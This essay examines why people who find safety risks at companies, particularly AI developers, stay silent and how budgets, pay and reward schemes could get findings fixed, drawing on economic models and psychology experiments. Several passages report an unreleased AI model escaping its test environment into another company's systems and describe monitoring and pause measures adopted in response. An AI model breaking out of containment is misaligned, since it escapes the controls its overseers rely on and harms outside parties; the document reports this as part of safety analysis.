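# Why finding a safety risk can damage a career, and how organisations can fund the fix

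## From a safety finding to a fix: the steps and who pays for them

A safety finding is evidence that a system could cause harm. Engineers get some findings before release, by trying to make the system fail, and others afterwards, from logs, complaints and accidents. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and software have long employed people to look for safety risks, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same.

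A safety finding is useful, but somebody has to pay for the fix, and a launch may have to wait for it. The executive behind the launch can lose money, time and face, and the person who reported the risk can end up with a worse performance rating or lose a project or a job.

Before a product becomes safer, someone has to look for a problem, find it and report it. Other people then have to rank it against everything else on their list, decide what to do about it, fund the fix, carry it out and check that it works. A finding can get lost at any of these steps, sometimes without anyone deciding to ignore it.

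### What counts as a finding

A finding shows that harm could happen, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a model under test tries to reach the internet and a firewall happens to stop it. An incident is an event that does cause harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, makes a similar distinction in *Name it to tame it*, which defines an "AI incident" as an event that results in actual harm and an "AI hazard" as an event that is only potentially harmful.

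Incidents usually yield findings of their own. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased model at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The gap in monitoring was a finding that someone could in principle have made months earlier, at much lower cost.

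A finding is a piece of evidence, while whistleblowing is the act of reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, often by going around one's own managers. A tester who files a bug report with the team lead is just doing the job. People tend to turn to whistleblowing when the usual reporting channels have failed, so an organisation whose channels work should need less of it.

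### How an AI model reaches release

An AI company trains a model and then tests it. Some tests, called evaluations, are standard sets of tasks that measure what the model can do. In others, called red-teaming, people attack or misuse the model to see how it fails. The company compares the results with its published safety framework, which sets out in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what safeguards they require. Then someone decides whether to launch the model.

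OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a fairly detailed public account of this process. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new Californian and European rules. OpenAI first runs evaluations that can be repeated cheaply on many models. If the scores suggest that a model may have crossed a danger threshold, OpenAI gathers slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert red-teaming and outside testing. It then judges the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If that risk is too high, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff record their reasoning and the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

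Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older and more basic safety document, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI has been rewriting this document since August 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out much the same sequence: identify the risk, assess the model without safeguards, add safeguards, assess again, and accept or refuse. Google says the Launch Review forum at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, approves model releases.

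This leaves plenty of room for judgement. When Google weighs the residual risk of misuse, for example, it considers what rival models already on the market can do, since a dangerous ability that is freely available elsewhere adds less risk. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic, another leading developer, made a firmer commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Decisions about safety now openly take the downsides of delay into account.

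A safety finding can now delay research as well as a product release. The Hugging Face break-in involved a model that no customer had used. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

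### Four roles and what each stands to lose

Four people or groups matter most in getting from a safety finding to a fix. The finder is the evaluator, red-teamer or engineer who notices the problem. The sponsor is the executive or team whose launch, budget or reputation the finding threatens. The fix owner is the named person responsible for getting the problem fixed. The budget holder controls the money, staff and computing power the fix needs. One person can hold two of these roles, and the sponsor is very often also the budget holder.

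Their interests diverge as soon as anyone starts looking for risks. Finders gain from a discovery, at least professionally, because their employer hired them to make discoveries. The sponsor was going to launch anyway, so a clean result gives them some reassurance, while a bad one can only delay the launch and cost money. The budget holder pays for the testing either way. There is usually no fix owner at this stage, so nobody has set aside time for a repair.

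Reporting a risk creates work for other people. The finder may earn credit or may suffer retaliation, which is punishment for reporting and ranges from dismissal to quiet exclusion from projects. The sponsor can no longer claim not to have known about the risk. The budget holder gets a useful early warning of an expense, but also a funding request that isn't in anyone's annual plan.

The next step is ranking the problem. The finder has a reason to rate it as serious, the sponsor has a reason to rate it as minor, and both may be sincere. The likely fix owner already has a full schedule, so will tend to interpret the problem narrowly. The budget holder benefits most from an honest ranking, because there is never enough money to fix everything, but usually knows the least about the technical details.

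The decision often falls to people who want the launch to happen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside inspection of AI companies, identifies this as a weakness of self-assessment, because the incentive to deploy can distort judgement of how much precaution is enough. The paper also gives some grounds for optimism. Government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems when they tested models before release, and the developers then addressed them. The institutes did not work for the sponsor, though the cases that became public may well be the ones that went smoothly.

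A finding that everyone accepts can still stall at the funding stage. Remediation, the work that removes or reduces a risk, takes money, staff time and computing power, and it delays the sponsor's launch. A budget holder who pays for it has very little to show for the money, because a prevented harm doesn't appear in the accounts. For the finder, approval of the funding is the first solid sign that reporting the risk was worth the trouble.

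The fix owner then has to do the work, usually by taking time from other projects, and is blamed if it runs late. The last step is closure, in which someone other than the fix owner confirms that the fix works. By now the sponsor wants to launch, the fix owner wants to move on, and the budget holder does not want to pay for more work. The finder is often the best person to run the check but also the least welcome, because a failed check reopens the whole process.

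OpenAI's published account of how it handles incidents covers most of the steps from finding to fix. The company describes how it detects a problem, judges its severity, investigates the root cause and implements "longer-term solutions", with a retrospective "if needed" to deal with actions still open. It does not say whose budget pays for those solutions, though its internal response plan may be more specific.

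### A finding that got through

Some safety findings do lead to a fix, and the best-documented recent case shows how much a company may have to give up for one. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it had concluded the night before, based on internal evaluations, that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, and would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

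Eleven days later, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also covers the response to the Hugging Face break-in. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Many research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. New monitoring was adding roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the 20% applies only to the monitored activity. OpenAI also decided in advance that its safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm.

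On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model met the critical threshold and so required stronger safeguards. The model's rollout began within days, according to Fortune (2026). The release came about a month after the first finding.

But Astra is a poor guide to what happens to ordinary findings. OpenAI had written down the threshold years before, the decision went to the top of the company, and one of its models had just broken into another firm. A flaw that matches no published threshold and is found when there has been no recent incident has none of these advantages.

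### Why a fix can pay for the company and not for the sponsor

In an invented example, a tester finds a flaw three weeks before a launch. The flaw has a 5% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, so the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, is $100 million. A fix would remove the risk completely, but it would cost $3 million and delay the launch, which would cost another $40 million. Real estimates would be far less certain than these figures.

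The fix is clearly worthwhile for the company, because it costs $43 million and avoids an expected loss of $100 million, for a net gain of $57 million. But the sponsor's unit bears the whole $43 million, since the fix comes out of its budget and the delay counts against its targets. If the harm occurred, the unit would bear only about a tenth of the loss. The rest would fall on other parts of the company, through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price.

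| | Whole company | Sponsor's unit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | $100 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the fix | −$3 million | −$3 million |
| Cost of the delay | −$40 million | −$40 million |
| Result of fixing the flaw | +$57 million | −$33 million |

Anyone who judges the fix by that unit's accounts will conclude that it loses $33 million, so even a careful and honest sponsor could refuse it.

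A decision-maker gains from fixing a flaw when *s* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* is its size, *s* is the share of it that the decision-maker bears, and *C* is the total cost of the fix. With these figures, the company should fix the flaw if the probability of harm is above 2.15%, but the sponsor's unit gains only if it is above 21.5%. This leaves a wide range of flaws that are worth fixing for the company but not for the unit that would have to pay.

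The argument will probably be over the 5% estimate, because nobody can measure the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the sponsor can persuade colleagues that the true figure is 2%, the expected loss drops to $40 million, and the fix costs more than it saves, even for the company. The sponsor is therefore likely to challenge the estimate, and perhaps to put pressure on the tester who made it.

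The example assumes that the company bears the whole $2 billion loss, but in practice customers and bystanders may bear much of it and never recover the money. If its share fell below 43%, the company too would lose by fixing the flaw, although society as a whole would still gain. Liability law and regulation deal with this gap between the company's interests and society's. The company itself can close the gap between its interests and its sponsor's, for instance by setting aside money and launch time before anyone knows what the fixes will be.

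### Fear and futility

The tester in the example can probably guess what the sponsor will say. That matters, since people keep quiet at work mainly because they fear punishment or believe that reporting will change nothing.

Employees may stay silent because speaking up seems futile at least as often as they do out of fear, though fear gets most of the attention. Lean Blog's *LinkedIn Poll on Barriers to Speaking Up* (2024) cites research by Ethan Burris, a professor who studies why employees speak up, in which futility ranked first among the reasons for silence and fear second. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*, a summary of a Harvard Business Review article, reports that a quarter of respondents had kept quiet about routine problems or possible improvements because raising them seemed a waste of time, and around 20% had withheld small day-to-day suggestions out of fear. Those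 answers concern everyday matters, and fear probably matters more when a report could stop a launch.

Fear of speaking up and the belief that it is futile often occur together. Queen's University's *Why employees hesitate to speak up at work* links the failure of Canada's Phoenix payroll system, which had cost the federal government $1.5 billion by the time of publication, to a culture that did not reward people for sharing bad news. Colleagues told employees who raised the alarm that they were not being team players. Staff who watched that happen could learn that speaking up was both risky and ineffective. BI Norwegian Business School (2021) also attributes silence to the wish to spare a boss or colleague embarrassment or to avoid extra work.

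Fear and futility need different remedies. Rules against retaliation, anonymous hotlines and legal protection make reporting less dangerous, so they mainly address fear. They don't change whether a fix is worth its cost to the sponsor. Even a tester with perfect job security would see the sponsor turn down a fix that costs the unit $33 million, and might reasonably not report the next risk. That tester would be right to expect no fix, so encouragement from managers will not help for long. NYU Stern describes three studies in which employees who felt powerless tended to stay silent, though the effect was much weaker when they saw their supervisor as open to input. But an open supervisor with no money for fixes can only listen, so changing what testers expect requires funding the fixes.

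A company can protect employees who report risks without setting up a way to act on their reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety documents of AI developers, including xAI, which was founded by Elon Musk. xAI promised that employees could report breaches of its framework anonymously and be protected from retaliation. The reviewers found no mention of anyone whose job was to challenge management on risk, a system for reporting risks to the board, or a central risk function, and they gave xAI zero on all three. On that evidence, an xAI employee who had some reason to feel safe making a report still had little reason to expect that anyone would be responsible for acting on it.

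## Why silence can be the better choice for the person who finds a risk

Someone who finds a risk has to decide whether to report it, and both fear and futility enter into the decision. Reporting pays for the finder if

*q* × *b* − *c* > 0

where *q* is the chance that reporting gets the risk fixed, *b* is what a fix is worth to the finder, and *c* is the personal cost of reporting. A finder who thinks reporting is futile believes that *q* is low, and one who is afraid believes that *c* is high.

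The value of a fix, *b*, covers professional pride, a clear conscience and any credit that follows. The downside of reporting, *c*, ranges from an evening spent writing the report to outright retaliation. It includes the dislike that people in experiments feel for whoever brings them bad news. Only the difference the report makes counts towards *q*. If ten testers have seen the same flaw, each can reasonably expect another to report it, so possibly nobody does.

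### The rule with numbers

Suppose that a fix is worth 10 to the person who finds a risk, that reporting the risk harms them by 6, and that a report has a 0.3 chance of leading to a fix. Reporting is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 6 = −3 to them, so they do better by keeping quiet. The company is considering protection against retaliation, which would reduce that harm to 4, and a budget for fixes, which would raise the chance of a fix to 0.5.

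| Measure | *q* | *b* | *c* | Value of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 10 | 6 | −3 |
| Protection alone | 0.3 | 10 | 4 | −1 |
| Funding alone | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | −1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | +1 |

A company that tried only one of these measures would get no extra reports from this finder, and might conclude that the measure was useless. A stronger measure could be enough on its own, though. The total would rise to +1 if protection reduced the harm to the finder to 2, or if a budget raised the chance of a fix to 0.7.

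Funding gives people who care more about the outcome a stronger reason to report, because *q* multiplies *b*. Raising *q* from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 2 to the value of reporting for a finder who values the fix at 10, but only 0.4 for one who values it at 2. To get the second finder to report, the company would probably have to remove almost all the personal downside of reporting or pay the finder for the report itself.

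Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and many people report risks because they think it is right, regardless of how the calculation comes out. For them, *b* is very high. But an organisation that relies on such people will hear about few risks from anyone else.

### Pay that depends on launches

Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee, seems to have had a very high *b*. He warned for years about a security flaw in Microsoft's software. His temporary fix required customers to switch off a popular feature that let people open nearly every program at work with a single logon. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws need attention, took no action. According to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, the centre reasoned that an attacker would already need access to a customer's own servers, so the flaw did not cross a "security boundary", a term the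 centre had not formally defined. Product managers also refused to act. Harris left in August 2020. Within months, ProPublica reported, Russian hackers had used the flaw to take data from US federal agencies in the SolarWinds attack.

The centre's technical argument may have been sincere, but the people who would have had to fix the flaw also had financial reasons to accept that argument. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), a reporter on the story said that product groups were often unmotivated to fix flaws because their pay depended on releasing new products and features. The response centre was receiving hundreds or even thousands of reports a month and lacked the staff to handle them. According to former employees' accounts in CPO Magazine, a trade publication, new features were the key to promotion and people who focused on security saw their careers stall. If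 those accounts are right, rewards for launches lowered *q* by giving product groups a reason to put off repairs, and raised *c* for anyone who kept asking for them.

A launch bonus is a fixed payment for launching a product, whatever happens to it afterwards. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that launches the features its engineers propose if they pass a noisy test. Firms commonly set the bar so that a feature with no effect passes 2.5% of the time. An engineer with a $100,000 launch bonus therefore expects $2,500 from testing such a feature, and will test it if they value the effort at less than that.

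Paying people a share of the product's long-run value instead runs into the problem of limited liability, meaning that a firm can take back only so much from an employee when a product does harm. In an invented example, a product has a 95% chance of earning the company $20 million and a 5% chance of losing it $2 billion. Launching it loses $81 million on average. An executive with a 0.1% share of both gains and losses would lose $81,000 on average and would not want to launch. But if the company can take back no more than $50,000, the executive gains $16,500 on average and does want to launch. A tester who reports the flaw threatens that gain. The cap distorts decisions most when the harm is rare and enormous, which is the kind of harm that safety teams worry about most.

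Liu and colleagues find that a pure launch bonus can still be the best contract for the firm. This is true when an ordinary feature is worth nothing, for instance, because the bonus leaves engineers a smaller share of the gains. But the employee in their model only decides whether to run a test, and nobody can report a danger, so their result does not account for any harm the bonus does by discouraging reports.

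Shares in the whole company should distort judgement less, but they can still discourage a tester from reporting a risk. In the earlier example, the fix was worth its cost to the company but not to the sponsor's unit, so a tester who owned shares would benefit from it. However, the share price may fall as soon as a launch is delayed, and investors may never hear about the disaster that the delay prevented. A short-term fall matters particularly to someone who hopes to sell soon after a stock market listing. Share grants can also be large. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Where dismissal means forfeiting shares, a large grant makes retaliation more frightening.

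### Looking less hard

Before anyone can report a risk, someone has to find it, and the same incentives affect how hard people look. If a tester has a chance *f* of finding something, and the search costs the tester *k* in time and effort, then searching pays if

*f* × (*q* × *b* − *c*) > *k*

With both protection and funding in place, reporting was worth +1, so a tester with a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw would put in extra effort worth up to 0.2. If reporting brings no net benefit, the tester would keep quiet about any flaw, so finding one is worth nothing and optional searching is not worthwhile. A finding may well have negative value, since most people dislike knowing about a danger they have decided not to mention.

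There are also psychological reasons to stay silent. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), which tests whether AI models look for safety evidence when looking is optional or has a downside, summarises earlier experiments on people. Players dividing money used uncertainty as an excuse to choose selfishly while still appearing fair. Similarly, a sponsor who does not know about a flaw can launch with a clear conscience, and a tester who senses this may not press the issue very hard.

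This kind of silence is hard to detect. The tester runs every required test but does not follow up an odd result or try the attack that would take another week. An investigator would find no suppressed report and no retaliation, because nobody has reported anything.

A manager who sees only that a test found no flaw may not be able to tell whether the product is safe or the test was poor. Suppose that three products in ten have a serious flaw, which a thorough test finds 80% of the time and a half-hearted test finds 20% of the time. The chance that a product is flawed falls from 30% to about 8% if a thorough test finds nothing, but only to about 26% if a half-hearted test finds nothing. A manager who mistakes a half-hearted test for a thorough one will therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about three.

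Managers could in principle correct for this by being suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tests whether people do so, using a laboratory game in which one player has private information and chooses whether to disclose it to another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information, and the receivers were not sceptical enough when they were told nothing. This was the result without repeated feedback, and managers who approve launches get very little feedback because most flawed products do not cause a disaster straight away. Their task is also harder than the one in the game, because silence may mean that the tester never looked and has no information to withhold.

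### What an employer has to pay for an early warning

If people lose by bringing bad news, an employer could pay them for it. The economists Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, worked out when this is necessary and what it costs. In their model an employer (the principal) hires an employee (the agent) to work on a project that will end in either a gain or a loss. Events happen in this order:

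1. The employer offers a contract that sets the employee's pay for each possible outcome. Pay cannot fall below some minimum.
2. The employee works carefully or carelessly, and the employer cannot see which.
3. The employee privately learns the project's chance of success. Careful work makes a high chance more likely.
4. The employee reports that chance, truthfully or otherwise.
5. The employer decides whether to stop the project.
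6. If the project continues, everyone sees whether it succeeds. The employer then pays the employee.

Suppose first that the employer never stops a project and uses warnings only to prepare for the outcome. It might, for example, license another firm's technology in case its own development fails. Because every project runs to the end, its result still gives evidence of how carefully the employee worked. The employer can therefore pay the same bonus for success whether or not the employee gave a warning. The employee neither gains nor loses by telling the truth, so the employer doesn't have to pay extra for the warning.

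If a warning leads the employer to stop the project, nobody will find out whether it would have succeeded, so the employer loses its only evidence about the employee's effort. The employee also loses any chance of the success bonus, and would rather keep quiet and hope the project succeeds. The employer therefore has to pay for the warning. Levitt and Snyder show that this payment should fall between the pay for success and the pay for a failure that came without warning. But paying for warnings also makes carelessness less costly to workers, because careless workers have more bad news to report. The employer therefore has to raise the success bonus as well to keep careful work worthwhile.

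This invented example uses their formulas to show roughly how large these effects can be. A project earns the employer 60 if it succeeds and loses 60 if it fails. Careful work takes effort that the employee counts as a loss of 1, and it raises the average chance of success from one half to two thirds. (The probability that the chance of success is below *x* is *x* with careless work and *x*² with careful work.) The minimum wage is zero.

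| Employer's policy | Pay for success | Pay for a warning that stops the project | Expected pay | Employer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop a project | 6 | none | 4 | 16 |
| Stop if the chance of success is below 50% | 12 | 6 | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| Stop if it is below 36% | 8.5 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 18.2 |

Suppose an employee learns that the project has a 40% chance of success, and the employer stops any project below 50%. Silence has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 and a warning pays 6, so the employee gives the warning. If warnings paid nothing, even an employee who saw only a 5% chance of success would stay silent, because 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 is still more than zero.

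The employer does best by stopping only projects with less than about a 36% chance of success. All projects that are more likely than not to fail lose money on average, but stopping every one of them more than doubles the expected pay and barely improves profit. The employer therefore lets a project with a 40% chance of success go ahead, although it loses 12 on average, because stopping such projects would raise the pay needed for careful work.

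The employer has to stick to this policy after hearing the bad news, when stopping the project would look better. If employees expect the employer to stop it anyway, the outcome is the 50% policy and a profit of 16.5. Levitt and Snyder find that in other cases an employer who cannot commit does better not to ask for warnings. One way to commit is to let the employee decide whether to stop. If the payments are set correctly, the employee stops exactly the projects that the employer would have chosen in advance to stop.

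### Does the model fit safety work?

In the model, a company that responded to a safety finding only by buying insurance could get honest reports without paying for them, but its customers would be no safer. People report safety risks so that someone will intervene, and under the model a company that intervenes has to pay for honest reports.

The advice to let some losing projects run applies less well to safety risks, because Levitt and Snyder count only the employer's own losses, while a safety failure can also hurt customers and bystanders. If a failure in the numerical example also cost outsiders 180, the project would need an 80% chance of success to break even, up from 50%. An employer that let a project run below that threshold to save on bonuses would leave outsiders to bear most of the loss.

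In other ways, honest warnings should be easier to get in safety work than the model suggests. In the model, the same employee does the work and gives the warning. A safety tester usually did not build the product, so halting it destroys evidence about the developers' effort, not the tester's. Levitt and Snyder similarly argue that independent auditors have no reason to hide bad news because they are not responsible for what they report. They also note that an employee whose pay does not depend on the report has no financial reason to lie. A tester who earns a flat salary and is separate from the project could therefore need little extra pay to report honestly.

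A fix also destroys less evidence than a cancellation, because the repaired product still launches and people can see how it performs. Levitt and Snyder think their reasoning also holds for milder interventions, such as adding resources to a project, so a fix probably still destroys some evidence. One of their examples is *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement, in which firms expect workers to identify problems and develop their own solutions. Firms reward workers for solving a problem instead of punishing them for its existence, which Levitt and Snyder say greatly increases the information that reaches senior managers.

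They also observe that nobody needs to worry whether airline pilots will report a fault, because pilots fly with the passengers. If an airline doubted its mechanics, it could send them along too. Sharing the danger directly raises *b* in the reporting rule, but few software testers share it.

### Paying people to look for bad news

Flat pay removes a reason to lie, but it doesn't encourage anyone to look for risks. *When and How to Reward Bad News* (Kuvalekar and Ravi, 2018) studies an employee who splits working time between looking for proof that a project will succeed and looking for proof that it will fail. The employee earns a wage while the project lasts, and the employer can end the project at any time.

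If the reward for proving failure is worth less to the employee than the wage, the employee spends nearly all the time looking for good news. The employee starts to look for flaws as well only when the employer is close to giving up, because a search that finds none reassures the employer and keeps the project alive. For example, a team may run a last-minute safety test to calm a nervous executive. Kuvalekar and Ravi suggest that employees often have no bad news to hide because their pay gave them no reason to look for any.

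In this model, the employer should reward bad news as much as good news, or not at all, because a smaller reward costs money without changing where the employee looks. Levitt and Snyder instead recommend paying less for a warning than for a success, because the employer in their model also has to motivate careful work on the project itself. Equal rewards seem better for a tester whose whole job is to evaluate the product, but success probably has to pay more for an engineer who builds the product and also notices its flaws.

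In Kuvalekar and Ravi's model, rewarding bad news is worth the expense when the search for flaws is informative enough and the project is costly to continue, but not when the search for success is extremely informative. In some cases between these, the employer should offer the reward only if the project looks promising at the start, because an optimistic employer does not expect to pay it very often. Kuvalekar and Ravi think ease of discovery may explain the spread of bug bounties, which are payments for finding flaws in software. The same reasoning would favour rewards in safety testing wherever a tester can demonstrate a dangerous failure by reproducing it.

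An employer can sometimes get bad news without paying for it and still act on it. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) considers an employee who bears the cost of the work and earns money only if the project succeeds. If this employee learns that the project is bad, they expect to earn too little to justify the effort and are happy to stop. This result holds only if further work on a bad project is wasteful and flaws turn up often enough that not finding one is a good sign. How much an employer must pay for bad news therefore seems to depend largely on whether the person who finds it gains from the project continuing, for example because they have a launch bonus or would lose their job when the project ends.

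Li's result changes if the project is still worth pursuing after the bad news, as it usually is after a safety finding. The employer then has to offer a larger reward for success to keep a discouraged employee working. Employees who have found nothing wrong may fake bad news to get that reward.

### Would rewards bring false alarms?

Li's employee has a reason to invent bad news, and critics of rewards for safety findings worry that rewards would create the same incentive. They would if the company paid for every report. In the first example, where reporting was worth −3, a payment of 4 per report would leave a genuine finder with +1, but it would also give 4 to anyone who invented a risk.

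Paying only for findings that a check confirms works much better. Suppose the company pays 5 for a confirmed finding, and its check confirms 90% of genuine findings and 10% of invented ones. A tester with a genuine finding gets an extra 4.5 on average, for a total of +1.5. An invented finding brings only 0.5 on average, which is unlikely to cover the effort and the risk to the tester's reputation. *Rewarding success and failure* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov, 2026) describes a stricter version from earlier work by Gerardi and Maestri, in which the employer pays for a report of failure only if it matches the truth that emerges later. This is difficult in safety work, because a successful fix prevents the harm that would have proved the tester right. Reproducing the flaw before anyone fixes it is often the best substitute.

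A strict check also discourages honest people who are unsure. If a finder has only a 50% chance of passing, the expected payment falls to 2.5 and the total to −0.5, even if the chance of a fix stays the same. Some of the most valuable warnings start with weak evidence, which is a reason to pay something for a careful report even if it turns out to be wrong. Khalil and colleagues find that paying for failure can be compatible with hard work, as long as success pays more. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Ederer and Manso in which combining rewards for failure and success encouraged innovation.

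Companies can often afford a lot of false alarms. Fixing the flaw in the earlier example was worth $57 million to the company. If it costs $1 million to check a report, the company could check 57 reports for every genuine flaw of that size before it lost money. But it needs people to do the checking. Where reports pile up unread, as they did at Microsoft's response centre, false alarms make every genuine report less likely to lead to a fix.

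### Do safety staff gain from finding risks?

One objection is that safety staff have plenty of reasons to report, because dramatic findings bring them attention and influence. People accuse whole companies of the same motive. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

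Ding agrees that a warning can advertise technical progress, but argues that this can be a reason to keep quiet. In Ding's model, an AI laboratory with proof of a danger decides whether to warn the public. A warning helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up its own research. Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most from this, so they withhold more of their findings.

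Ding also finds that rewarding warnings can backfire. A subsidy produces more warnings, but can also make the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Over part of the range, doubling what a laboratory gains from reporting quadruples the overall chance that the rival accelerates. A laboratory whose only gain from a warning is a safer world will warn only when doing so lowers the overall risk of an accident. A subsidised laboratory may warn even when doing so raises that risk. Ding concludes that, if the aim is to minimise accidents, a subsidy makes sense only for laboratories with little of their own to lose from an accident, and that it needs a cap.

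Ding's argument is about public warnings, whereas a report inside a company need not alert any rival. The objection is partly right for individual testers, because credit for findings raises *b* and some people build careers on it. But credit tends to go to findings that are new, striking and safe for the employer to publish. A tester who wants recognition has reason to look for those and neglect duller flaws that may be more likely to hurt someone. If a tester finds an ordinary flaw three weeks before a launch, the tester gets little recognition and the sponsor still misses the launch date.

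## How managers and colleagues treat people who bring bad news

The sponsor may also come to like the tester less for reporting a flaw the tester did not cause. People tend to dislike whoever gives them bad news, even when that person plainly had no influence on it. This dislike adds to *c*, the personal cost of reporting.

### Disliking the messenger

John, Blunden and Liu (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger*, ran eleven experiments to test whether people dislike those who bring them bad news. In the first, a laboratory study that they registered in advance, participants could win $2 in a random draw. One research assistant picked a number from a hat, and participants won or lost depending on whether it was odd or even. A second assistant, the messenger, read the number out. Participants who lost rated the messenger as less likeable than winners did. Paterson (2020), in *The Risk of Being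 the Bearer of Bad News*, notes that participants accepted that the messenger had no control over the draw.

Later experiments narrowed down the cause. *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes one in which participants imagined a hospital visit with two nurses. One nurse gave them a skin biopsy result, and the other was there to schedule a follow-up appointment. When the result was bad, participants gave lower ratings only to the nurse who delivered it. Other participants imagined an airline employee announcing a three-hour delay. They rated the employee especially low if another plane had taken their flight's departure slot, which seemed less fair than a delay that kept all the flights in order. John and colleagues think that people look for an explanation when bad news surprises them, and that the messenger is the nearest person to blame.

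People also suspect the messenger's motives. In one experiment, participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought the research assistant who told them had been hoping they would lose.

Participants were kinder to messengers whose motives were clearly good. In one version of the draw described in Everyday Psych's *The Bearer of Bad News*, the assistant also stood to win money if the participant won, and participants judged the assistant less harshly. Apologising or expressing sympathy did not have this effect. Associations Now's *How to Bear (and Be the Bearer of) Bad News* (2019) quotes the researchers' advice that messengers state their good intentions before giving the news. It also quotes their view that warning people about their tendency to blame the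 messenger is unlikely to work. Training a company's sponsors to be fair therefore probably won't solve the problem.

It is awkward to give safety testers a stake in the launch alongside its sponsor, because a launch bonus that made a tester look like the sponsor's ally would also give the tester a reason to hide flaws.

The experiments measured how much people liked a stranger after a small or imagined loss, not what happened to anyone's career. In some ways, a tester at an AI company should expect worse treatment. The research assistant in the main experiment drew a losing number by chance, but a tester chooses to look for flaws and may earn credit for finding one. A sponsor therefore has more reason to suspect that the safety team wanted the launch to fail than the losing participants had to suspect the assistant. In one of the eleven experiments, people also judged bearers of bad news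 to be less competent, and that opinion could easily affect a performance rating.

People dislike the bearer of bad news more when the news surprises them, and a company can reduce that surprise. A sponsor who sees test results every week and expects some to be bad will probably resent the tester less than one who first hears of a serious flaw three weeks before a launch.

### Softening the message

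Messengers seem to expect a bad reception. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, Rosen and Tesser (1970) had participants tell another person to phone home, where either good or bad news was waiting. Participants were less willing to say what kind of news it was when it was bad. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, from keeping "mum about undesirable messages". In *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, Dibble (2008) still described the effect as robust.

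*On Lies and Hard Truths* found that people in a laboratory game were less willing to send a hard truth than a dishonest message. Senders expected receivers to follow either kind of message about equally often, so a belief that nobody would listen cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that sending the hard truth was uncomfortable.

People whose job requires them to give bad news may tone it down. *Physicians’ Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice* reports that doctors often play down how serious a diagnosis is because they fear the patient will lose hope. Similarly, safety evaluators have to write something in the test report, but they can follow every reporting rule and still describe an alarming result as "some residual risk".

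*Organizational Silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) extends the argument from individuals to whole companies. It argues that managers dislike negative feedback and often believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Managers with these beliefs keep decisions at the top and set up few ways for criticism to reach them. Employees discuss what they see with each other and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or futile. The paper is theoretical and has no new data, but it explains how a capable new employee can learn to keep quiet within months without a bad experience of their own.

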